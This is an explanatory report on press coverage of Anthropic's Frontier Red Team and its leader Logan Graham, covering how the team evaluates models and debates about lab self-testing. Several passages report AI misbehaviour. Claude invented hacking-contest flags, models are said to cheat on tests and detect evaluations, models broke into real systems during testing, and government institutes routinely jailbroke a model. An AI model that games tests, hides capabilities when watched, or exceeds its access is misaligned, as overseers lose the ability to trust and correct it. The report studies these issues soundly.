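# Logan Graham in the press: coverage of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, 2024 to 2026

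## Who Logan Graham is and what the Frontier Red Team does

Logan Graham leads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. The team tests those models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since late 2024, the Wall Street Journal, Fortune, CBS's *60 Minutes* and other outlets have used Graham and the team to show how an AI company judges the danger of its own products. Much of the coverage is about how far anyone should trust these lab-run risk assessments, which are done by the company that built the model and wants to release it.

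### Graham's career

The CV Graham gave Congress in December 2025 lists an economics degree from the University of British Columbia, followed by a doctorate at Oxford from 2015 to 2020. The thesis was about machine learning and causality, and how people can understand the reasons for a system's decisions. During those years, Graham also held two short research jobs, at X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and at the British company Babylon Health.

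From July 2020 to July 2022 Graham worked at 10 Downing Street as a special adviser to the Prime Minister, covering AI, technology security, data policy and £55 billion of research funding. In the CV he says he conceived and wrote the UK's National AI Strategy, and he lists the government's biosecurity strategy among those he oversaw, though people use CVs to claim credit and national strategies tend to have many contributors. Two years of briefing ministers and generals is unusual training for someone who runs tests on software, but it fits a team whose findings go to governments as well as engineers.

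Graham joined Anthropic in November 2022. Graham's CV lists the job from that date as head of the Frontier Red Team, but Anthropic was still describing a team it was "building up" in July 2023, so there was probably not much of a team at first. In 2020, Graham was one of many co-authors of a paper on how AI developers could support their claims in ways that others can verify, a question relevant to the rest of this report.

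### A red team pointed at the company's own product

A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. An ordinary security red team tries to break into the systems of the organisation it works for, then reports the weaknesses it finds so the organisation can fix them. Graham told Sharon Goldman of Fortune that the Frontier Red Team, by contrast, exists to protect society from Anthropic's own models (Goldman, 2025, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*). At a bank, for example, a security red team would check whether a burglar could get into the vault, while a team like Graham's would check whether a customer could use the bank's new product to rob somebody else.

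Anthropic benefits from closing a security hole in its own network. But if the Frontier Red Team finds that a new model could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic may have to delay the product or add filters that irritate paying customers, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

Graham told Goldman that the team also tries to work out what AI will be able to do a year from now that it cannot do yet, which means building tests for abilities no model has shown so far.

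The team is small. It reportedly had 11 people in January 2025, and about 15 that September, according to Goldman. Graham's December 2025 CV lists 15 researchers and "dozens of external contractors". When Goldman met the team, it included a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Graham said the quality he most wanted in a recruit was "craftiness". The team is part of Anthropic's policy division and publishes much of what it finds.

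In November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page described the team's mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". Recent posts on the page describe defensive work that goes well beyond attacking a model to see how it responds, including a scanner that looks for flaws in open-source software and a project that used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 software libraries.

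### How an eval works

Much of the testing uses evals, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Goldman reported that the team runs thousands of them. To see the parts of an eval in a harmless example, suppose that a company wants to know whether its new model could guide a complete beginner through repairing a bicycle, and that for some reason this would be bad.

1. The company asks experienced mechanics what a repair really takes. Knowing the name of a part gets nobody riding. A beginner needs a long chain of correct steps in the right order.
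2. The mechanics write 100 questions covering that chain. They keep the questions off the internet, so that the model cannot have met them in training.
3. People take the test. Mechanics get 80 right on average, and beginners with a search engine get 35.
4. Before anyone tests the model, the company writes down a threshold and a consequence: if the model scores 70 or more, it goes on sale only with a filter that blocks repair advice.
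5. Testers run a version of the model that does not refuse such questions, since a refusal would hide what the model knows. It scores 74.
6. The company adds the filter.

Fixing the threshold in advance matters most, because a company that waits for the score can nearly always find a reason to accept it. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic says it settles evaluation plans and thresholds beforehand, and argues that this lets it develop models faster because it can do so with more confidence.

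The scoring rule can matter almost as much as the threshold. Anthropic reports some hacking results as the share of problems a model solves within five attempts. If a model solves each problem one time in five, and the attempts are independent, it scores 20% on single attempts but about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) when given five. Which rule is right depends on the threat. A hacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked, whereas someone following laboratory instructions may be unable to tell the one good answer from the four bad ones.

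The team's real evals began with human experts. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's model. They used an interface without the usual monitoring and learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its refusals. They first had to decide which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would have to be. Because experts are slow, expensive and scarce, Anthropic aimed to turn that knowledge into automated tests it could repeat on each new model.

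According to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, a summary of a TIME magazine investigation, five members of the team were at a conference in February 2025 when they received the results of a controlled trial. The results indicated that a forthcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five spent hours on the data in their hotel room but still did not know whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

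In its progress report that March, Anthropic described a small study of this type. Novices with access to the model planned somewhat better than novices without it, a difference that researchers call uplift. But even the best plan by someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. That conclusion depends on a judgement about how much uplift is too much, as well as on the scores.

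### The three areas

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest of the team's areas to measure, because it is clear whether a break-in has worked. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which involve exploiting a flaw in a practice system to recover a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that, in less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of one set written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of it. On Cybench, a public benchmark of such exercises, the share Claude solved within five attempts rose from about 5% to about a third.

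The team also worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test Claude on simulated networks of around 50 machines. Claude failed on its own, but with a set of tools that researchers had built for the purpose, it reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. These results are now outdated, since in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at exploiting software flaws.

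The next area is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most of the published work is on biology. Biology is difficult because the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm, as Anthropic notes at the start of *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind Claude). On a test of troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, Claude went from scoring below world-class virologists to scoring comfortably above them within a year. It remained worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures, and answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

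Because much of the information about nuclear weapons is secret, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, runs its own tests of Claude in a classified setting. Goldman reported that the models did not reveal sensitive nuclear information.

Autonomy, the last area, is a model's ability to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. It increases the risk in the other two areas, because a model that can carry out a whole task doesn't need a capable person to act on its answers. Anthropic describes two unusual autonomy projects on the team's blog. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, and Project Fetch measured how much Claude helped staff handle a robot dog. Both are much easier to cover in a newspaper than a virology test. They are closer to demonstrations than to evals in the strict sense,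 since no model release depended on whether the shop made money.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the ASL scale

In 2024 and 2025, the relevant thresholds were in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for matching safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic (2025) dates the first version to September 2023. The policy's central pledge, Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME, was not to release certain models until the company had safety measures capable of constraining them.

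The policy sorted danger and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None in particular |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous knowledge, but is too unreliable to be of use or adds little to a search engine | Training to refuse harmful requests; basic security |
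| ASL-3 | Could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make or use a CBRN weapon, or shows early autonomy | Filters on dangerous answers; much tighter security against theft |
| ASL-4 | Could substantially help a state's own weapons programme, or shows far greater autonomy | Stricter again, though Anthropic had not set them out in full |

The security column is mostly about a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

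Nearly all the coverage of these years concerns the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models were getting closer to ASL-3. Two months later, based on the Frontier Red Team's assessments, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and called this a "precautionary and provisional action". Goldman took the designation to mean that Opus 4 significantly enhances a user's ability to obtain or make such weapons. Anthropic made a weaker claim, that it had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. A company can remain uncertain about this for a long time even after running evals, and under the RSP Anthropic added the safeguards anyway.

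In July 2023 Anthropic warned that misuse of AI in biology could become a real risk within two to three years. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place 22 months later, roughly in line with that forecast. This is decent evidence that the company could predict its own test results, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself, which depends on equipment, skill and intent that no question set measures.

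Anthropic rewrote the policy in early 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes by August.

### Main coverage, 2024 to 2026

Graham's CV also names the Washington Post among the outlets that had featured the team's work by December 2025, without a title or date.

- **Winter 2024–25:** The Wall Street Journal profiles the team.
- **5 August 2025:** Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) covers Claude's record in hacking contests, in one of which an animation of swimming fish defeated it. Graham predicts that models will soon be far better at such work.
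- **4 September 2025:** Goldman's profile of the team appears in Fortune.
- **November 2025:** CBS's *60 Minutes* features Graham and the team.
- **December 2025:** The Wall Street Journal lets Claude run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The machine ends more than $1,000 in the red, as Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, relates. In Futurism's *King Claudius*, Graham calls the result "enormous progress".
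- **Early 2026:** TIME publishes the investigation with the hotel-room episode.
- **24 April 2026:** Graham gives a television interview of almost 17 minutes, Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Logan Graham addresses Mythos investigation and the future of cybersecurity* (2026).
- **23 July 2026:** Graham argues for safety standards across the whole industry, as reported by Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, also for Fox Business.

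## The Wall Street Journal, winter 2024–25: can a company test its own model?

In December 2024 the reporter Sam Schechner profiled the Frontier Red Team under the headline *Their Job Is to Push Computers Toward AI Doom*. Schechner told the story again on 14 January 2025 in the Wall Street Journal podcast episode *What's the Worst AI Can Do?*, in which Graham explained how the tests work. The paper advertised the episode with a question about how close AI was to building a catastrophic bioweapon, but the episode centred on a less dramatic case, in which a company had to decide whether its new model was still harmless enough to sell in the usual way.

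### The autumn 2024 tests

The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Before the release, Graham's team had to determine whether it still belonged at ASL-2 or had reached ASL-3. In another podcast, The Wall Street Journal described the team's method as making AI safer by asking it to do dangerous things. The team asked the model thousands of questions, and Graham received the scores over Slack. He was confident that the model was ASL-2.

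Asking thousands of questions makes a score precise. If a model gets about half of 2,000 questions right, chance alone would move the result by roughly two percentage points either way, compared with about 15 points on a test of 40 questions. But a precise score can still measure the wrong thing if none of the questions covers the step that stops amateurs from building a weapon, and adding more questions of the same kind won't fix that.

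To assess autonomy, the team asked whether the model could do the work of a junior research engineer. This is a sensible standard for an AI company, which employs such people and knows what they do. The ability also matters a lot, because a company whose model can do that job can run many copies of it and speed up the development of the next model. But a test can't cover a whole job. Testers have to choose parts of the work that take hours and have a checkable answer, then guess how well the model would do the rest.

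Graham also wanted to make the tests so fast and cheap that no lab would skip them, which is probably the most ambitious goal in the episode. Labs race each other to release models, and a slow, expensive safety test is an obvious thing to cut when a competitor is about to launch.

### The joke and the doubt

Schechner's joke about a company testing its own product and finding it safe has a serious point. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerous. A careful company passes every safe model and one in ten of the dangerous ones, so a model it passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A careless company also passes every safe model, but it passes nine in ten of the dangerous ones, so the chance is about 9%. Both companies pass more than nine models in ten, and an outsider can only tell them apart by seeing what happens when a test goes badly. The autumn 2024 tests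 went well, so they couldn't show outsiders which kind of company Anthropic was.

The definitions of the levels were another weak point. The episode defined ASL-3 only loosely and didn't define ASL-4. Anthropic's written policy was more specific, but its ASL-3 threshold still depended on the word "significantly", and people can disagree about what is significant even when they have the same data. A company can't commit in advance to what it will do at the next level if it hasn't defined that level.

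Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more basic doubt. He told the Journal that we lack "a method of safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems", a remark Goldman later repeated in Fortune. If he is right, replacing Anthropic's testers with neutral ones would not solve the problem, since they would have no reliable method either.

Testing a model effectively is difficult because it is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers phrased the task badly or gave it the wrong tools. Russell's other word, "safely", probably seemed less pressing in early 2025, when most of the tests were questions and practice hacking exercises.

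### Two governments test the same model

Schechner's joke had a partial answer before the podcast came out. In November 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Before the model's release, the institutes' own engineers and scientists had tested it for a limited period and given Anthropic their findings.

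The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, as well as how well its safeguards held up. They asked it questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, had experts watch it work, and tried to get it to answer requests it was meant to refuse. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

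| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

These figures fit Graham's view that the model was a modest step up, but some of the gaps are tiny. On the American cybersecurity test, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40, and the institutes warned that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

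Only the American institute published biology results. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model did about as well as the comparison models and, in most instances, significantly worse than human experts. The institute then gave the model bioinformatics tools, which are programs for analysing biological data. Its performance rose, and at times it beat the experts. A tester who had stopped after the first round would have had a noticeably lower opinion of the model, which illustrates Russell's point.

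In most cases US AISI got past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public, and UK AISI found that it could do so routinely. Both institutes noted that this matched earlier research on other AI systems and that companies have further ways of preventing misuse. Still, the results suggest that the case for releasing the model at ASL-2 depended mainly on how little it could help an attacker, rather than on its refusals.

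Outsiders had now examined the model, which is better than taking Anthropic's word for it. But they did not declare it safe or assign it an ASL. They called their findings preliminary, said that more time and resources might change the conclusions, and said that the safeguard results alone could not determine the model's risks. They also needed Anthropic's agreement to do the testing. Their involvement is a fairly good reply to the joke but a much weaker answer to Russell, because the institutes used the same kinds of test whose reliability was in doubt.

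### The ten-day delay, February 2025

A month after the podcast, a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet went badly. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) begins with a Slack message to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in mid-February, days before the model's release. Senior members of the safety team were worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons.

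TIME's March 2026 account starts with the hotel room described in the previous section. Hvylya adds that the hotel was in Santa Clara, California, and that the five testers turned a bed on its side to use as a desk.

Bloomberg describes senior safety staff taking a concern to the chief executive under commercial pressure, while TIME describes five testers trying to work out what their own data meant. Bloomberg also makes the concern conditional on weak safeguards, and the length of the delay comes from TIME. The accounts are compatible if the testers saw the results first and somebody then wrote to Amodei, though the order could have been different.

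Both stories reflect well on Anthropic, so their sourcing matters. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes spending three days at the company's headquarters, conducting nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers, and receiving "deep access" from its press staff. The hotel-room scene therefore probably came from people at Anthropic. It may still be accurate, and Bloomberg had reported the concern ten months earlier, but no outsider is known to have witnessed the scene.

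No single score resolved the doubt, so Anthropic made a judgement and released Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 on 24 February. The following month, it set out its evidence in the progress report on the Frontier Red Team. The main evidence was the small study mentioned in the previous section, in which Claude gave novices some uplift but not a workable plan. The participants were Anthropic employees and people recruited through an outside firm, Sepal AI, and some used a version of Claude that was less likely to refuse.

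The experts Anthropic consulted disagreed. Some saw improvement in the model's knowledge, while others thought it made too many critical errors for an attack to succeed from start to finish. Anthropic also drew on new tests by the American and British institutes when it chose the safety level, and concluded that its models still fell short of the threshold.

The trial described in the progress report is probably the one that alarmed the team, or a closely related one, but the report does not mention a delay. The report's claim that the team's work speeds Anthropic up may be true over several years, but in February 2025 the testing delayed a release by ten days. Omitting the delay seems like a mistake even from the company's point of view, because it is the best evidence from this period that a worrying result could hold up a release.

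The delay counts against the idea that Anthropic would have approved any model, because even ten days matters when competitors are rushing out models of their own. But it was a small setback, and Anthropic then released the model at the same safety level as its predecessor. The company took a more substantial step three months later, when it adopted ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. And if five specialists with the full data could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, then the threshold was too vague, the test was too weak, or both.

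### Russell's question in 2026

By mid-2026, the word "safely" was hard to dismiss. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, a week before Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into outsiders' real systems during evaluations.

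Testing models effectively had become harder too. Some evaluators told Axios that their time to study a model before release had shrunk from weeks to days. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Many models scored so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests were no longer useful for comparing them, and harder tests were expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, had been asked for a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

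This makes it harder to build the tests Graham hopes for, ones too fast and cheap to skip. Automated question sets can be cheap to run, but many have become too easy for current models, and the tests that still distinguish strong models require more computing, expert time and secret material. A large AI company can provide these more easily than the outsiders who are supposed to check its work.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, told Axios that models were also starting to cheat more and to detect when someone was testing them. Chan said evaluators got short testing windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, and that "you have to stay on their good side."

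In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, a much higher bar than doing a junior engineer's job. That judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, received scores on 212 benchmarks and other information from Anthropic, and let the company review and edit its summary.

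METR's best-known verdict on Anthropic from this period concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. It appears in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The 2024 tests were mostly about misuse, meaning a person using Claude to do harm. Misalignment is harder to test for. Testers can get round a model's refusals, but a misaligned model might behave well because it has recognised the test. Among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the possibilities that models notice evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

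Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

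None of this shows that Graham's team was wrong about biology or hacking in 2024. But in both years the main reassurance was that the model couldn't yet do enough damage, and that reassurance weakens with each new model.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had since started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said the aim was to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. The update came out five days before the misalignment review, but after METR had agreed to do the review.

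The first results came in November, and they bear directly on the yardstick from the podcast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But with better access, it found reason to disagree with the company about the early warning threshold for automating AI research, which it thought it plausible those models had already crossed.

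The public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. These gave readers who doubted Anthropic a useful second opinion, but readers could not check most of the reasoning behind it.

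Better access also does not resolve Russell's original complaint. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of auditing AI companies was premature because there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra found it hard to tell whether training had just taught the models to game the tests. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

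## Fortune in September 2025: a safety team that is also told to publicise

On 4 September 2025, Fortune published Sharon Goldman's profile of the Frontier Red Team. Goldman was more interested in why Anthropic was so keen to talk about its test results than in whether a company could test its own model, which had interested The Wall Street Journal. She argued that the team probed risks, warned the public about them, and acted as "a kind of marketing tool" for Anthropic's reputation.

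Goldman met Graham in a Las Vegas café just before DEF CON, the world's largest hacker convention. Keane Lucas, a team member and former US Air Force captain, gave a talk at the convention about Claude's results in hacking contests. Claude had beaten many human competitors, but when overwhelmed it had also written philosophical musings about security, and it had made up "flags", the codes that prove a break-in has worked. In the week the profile appeared, Anthropic announced it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion.

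### Graham's case for publicity

Graham knew of no other team with the explicit job of finding these risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". He thought it was very important for the public to know, and said the team had worked out which information was too sensitive to share and who should deal with it.

The case for publicity is strongest in hacking. If Claude can break into a network, other companies' models will probably be able to soon, and adding filters to Claude won't protect anyone from those models, so people who run networks need the warning. Lucas similarly argued that defenders should be using the same tools.

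Graham also called himself "AGI-pilled" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), meaning he believes AI models will keep getting better. He thought people who chose to join the team were probably more AGI-pilled than most. This belief is useful in testers because someone who expects a dangerous ability will look harder for it, and the "craftiness" Graham wanted in recruits helps them find it. But such people may also be quick to read an ambiguous result as progress.

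The profile ended with Graham saying he wanted people to see "a bright future" but also to realise that "we can't just go there blindly".

### Clark's division and the secret tests

The team belongs to the policy division run by Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder who previously led policy work at OpenAI. Anthropic's other safety and security teams report to its technical leadership, and the equivalent teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also closer to research and technical security. Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". He said the team produces evidence for public debate as well as for the company's own decisions, so it made sense to put it with the people who talk to governments. Anthropic also names policymakers first among the readers it hopes the team's blog will help.

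Clark said he expected the work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems", but that its main purpose was to learn about safety.

Clark also used the team's results to argue that AI progress had not slowed down. Anthropic had told the White House to expect "really powerful systems" by late 2026 or early 2027, and he said this forecast came directly from the team's new tests, including long, multi-step hacking tasks. Scores on the tests kept rising. Clark said he knew the tests were "impossible to game" because Anthropic had never published them and they were not on the internet.

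Keeping a test secret prevents a model from learning the answers in training. But it also stops outsiders from checking whether the tasks are hard, whether the scoring is fair, or whether the company has trained its models on very similar problems. They also can't see which tests Clark left out. If a company had ten private tests, and scores rose on six and stalled on four, an executive could truthfully describe only the six. One remedy is for an outside body to write the questions, keep them private and run the test itself.

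Clark was right about the direction, at least in hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. This is better evidence than a rising score on a secret test, because the software's makers can check whether a flaw is real.

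### What ASL-3 meant for Claude Opus 4

Goldman's main example of the team's influence was the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first model under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the standard because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, but Goldman treated the designation as a finding that it was. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the RSP required the stricter standard for any model the company couldn't show was sufficiently far below the threshold.

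The longer account, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that uncertainty. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic released the model while still evaluating it, and said it might go back to ASL-2 protections if these proved sufficient.

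Fortune's explanation differs from Anthropic's in two smaller ways. Goldman wrote that ASL-3 also marks a system with early signs of autonomy. That was part of the scale's older definition, but Anthropic's reasons for activating ASL-3 concerned only CBRN weapons. She also described safeguards against questions about chemical and nuclear weapons. Claude was already trained to refuse such questions, but the new filters initially covered only biological weapons.

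These filters are separate language models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on those examples. The main target was the "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards reliably enough to extract a long series of dangerous answers. Anthropic was not trying to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

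Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy out, giving the company time to notice.

Goldman's misreading made Opus 4 seem more dangerous than Anthropic had shown it to be, and it also made Anthropic look more impressive. A company can benefit from such a misreading without having said anything false.

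### Incentives, trust and regulatory capture

Jen Weedon, who lectures at Columbia University and studies how to red-team AI systems, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She thought that placing the team in policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and that it showed how safety talk "doubles as strategy".

Clark answered that the evidence is meant for the public as well as the company. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the incentive. A policy team answers to people who benefit when governments take AI risk seriously, so it may feel pressure to find something alarming. A team under technical leadership may instead feel pressure to find a model safe, because its leaders want to release it. Graham's team could feel both pressures, since its results also affect releases. The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the pressure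 to find a model safe did not always prevail.

Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defence technology executive, saw the same arrangement as good business. She said that in AI, trust "often accelerates scale" and determines who gets the most valuable government work. Anthropic seemed to agree, since in July 2025 it had set up a national security advisory council that included former senators and senior defence officials.

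Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) recounts that in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to loosen its limits on military use or risk being labelled a "supply chain risk". The dispute was over mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that work without human involvement. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A defence official told Axios that the Pentagon's difficulty was that "they are that good", which suggests that Claude's performance had given Anthropic more leverage than its reputation for safety had.

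Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, thought that the catastrophic risks were overblown and that current models were "dumber than a cat". But a model that is good at something harmful is dangerous even if it lacks a cat's understanding of the world, and the flaws Mythos found are strong evidence that models can have such skills. They are much weaker evidence about biology, where a plan still has to work in a laboratory, or about human extinction.

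Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Dario Amodei of regulatory capture, here meaning frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals. Huang also claimed that Amodei wanted to "control the entire industry". Amodei called this "an outrageous lie" and a "bad-faith distortion".

Neither man can prove Amodei's motives, so it is more useful to look at what Anthropic asks for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that regulators try to spare smaller companies unnecessary costs. A company that only wanted to keep out small competitors would not write this, although a rich company can still afford compliance more easily than a poorer one. Government intervention has also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the US Commerce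 Department ordered the company to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its release.

### Newport and Coxon on the marketing charge

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a much angrier version of the marketing charge in a New York Times essay in June 2026. Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, a summary of the essay, he imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

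Newport argues that the companies' conduct is indefensible whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, they should stop at once and do all they can to stop the others. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Anthropic responds that the danger is real, that others will build the technology anyway, and that it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. Newport rejected this kind of reasoning in the PBS interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), saying that no principle of product safety lets a company release something harmful because another country is doing the same. This is right for ordinary products. But Anthropic claims that the world would be less safe if it alone stopped, and the comparison with Ford doesn't address that, because one carmaker's recall doesn't make other companies' trucks more dangerous.

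In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said his fears were not a "marketing stunt", and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*). One reply came from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Newport quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

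This is good evidence that many people at Anthropic mean what they say. People trying to advertise their employer's products would be unlikely to resign and tell the public that it is reckless. Newport seems largely to accept this. Even in June he thought Silicon Valley culture explained the warnings better than recruiting or regulatory capture did, and in September he guessed that the companies were acting on a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. That still leaves the first half of the dilemma, which is that people who believe this should stop.

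Sincere warnings can still be good marketing, and a policy division can choose which ones to promote. But the report that provoked Newport's essay was a forecast about AI improving itself beyond human control. Much of what Graham's team publishes describes what a model has already done in a test, which outsiders can try to repeat.

### The outside ratings

Goldman also cited two nonprofits that thought Anthropic was doing too little. SaferAI had found "unacceptable" levels of risk management at the top AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute had found a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety".

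SaferAI's July 2025 study scored companies' written safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a company got 0% for a practice its framework didn't mention and 100% for one it had put into effect in an exemplary way. Anthropic came first with 35%, which SaferAI still rated as weak.

That December, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered twelve developers and calculated that a company which adopted every leading practice already in use would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other, so the usual excuse that nobody knows how to do better only partly explains their low scores.

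The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic again came first, with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more powerful AI, and no company scored higher in that category.

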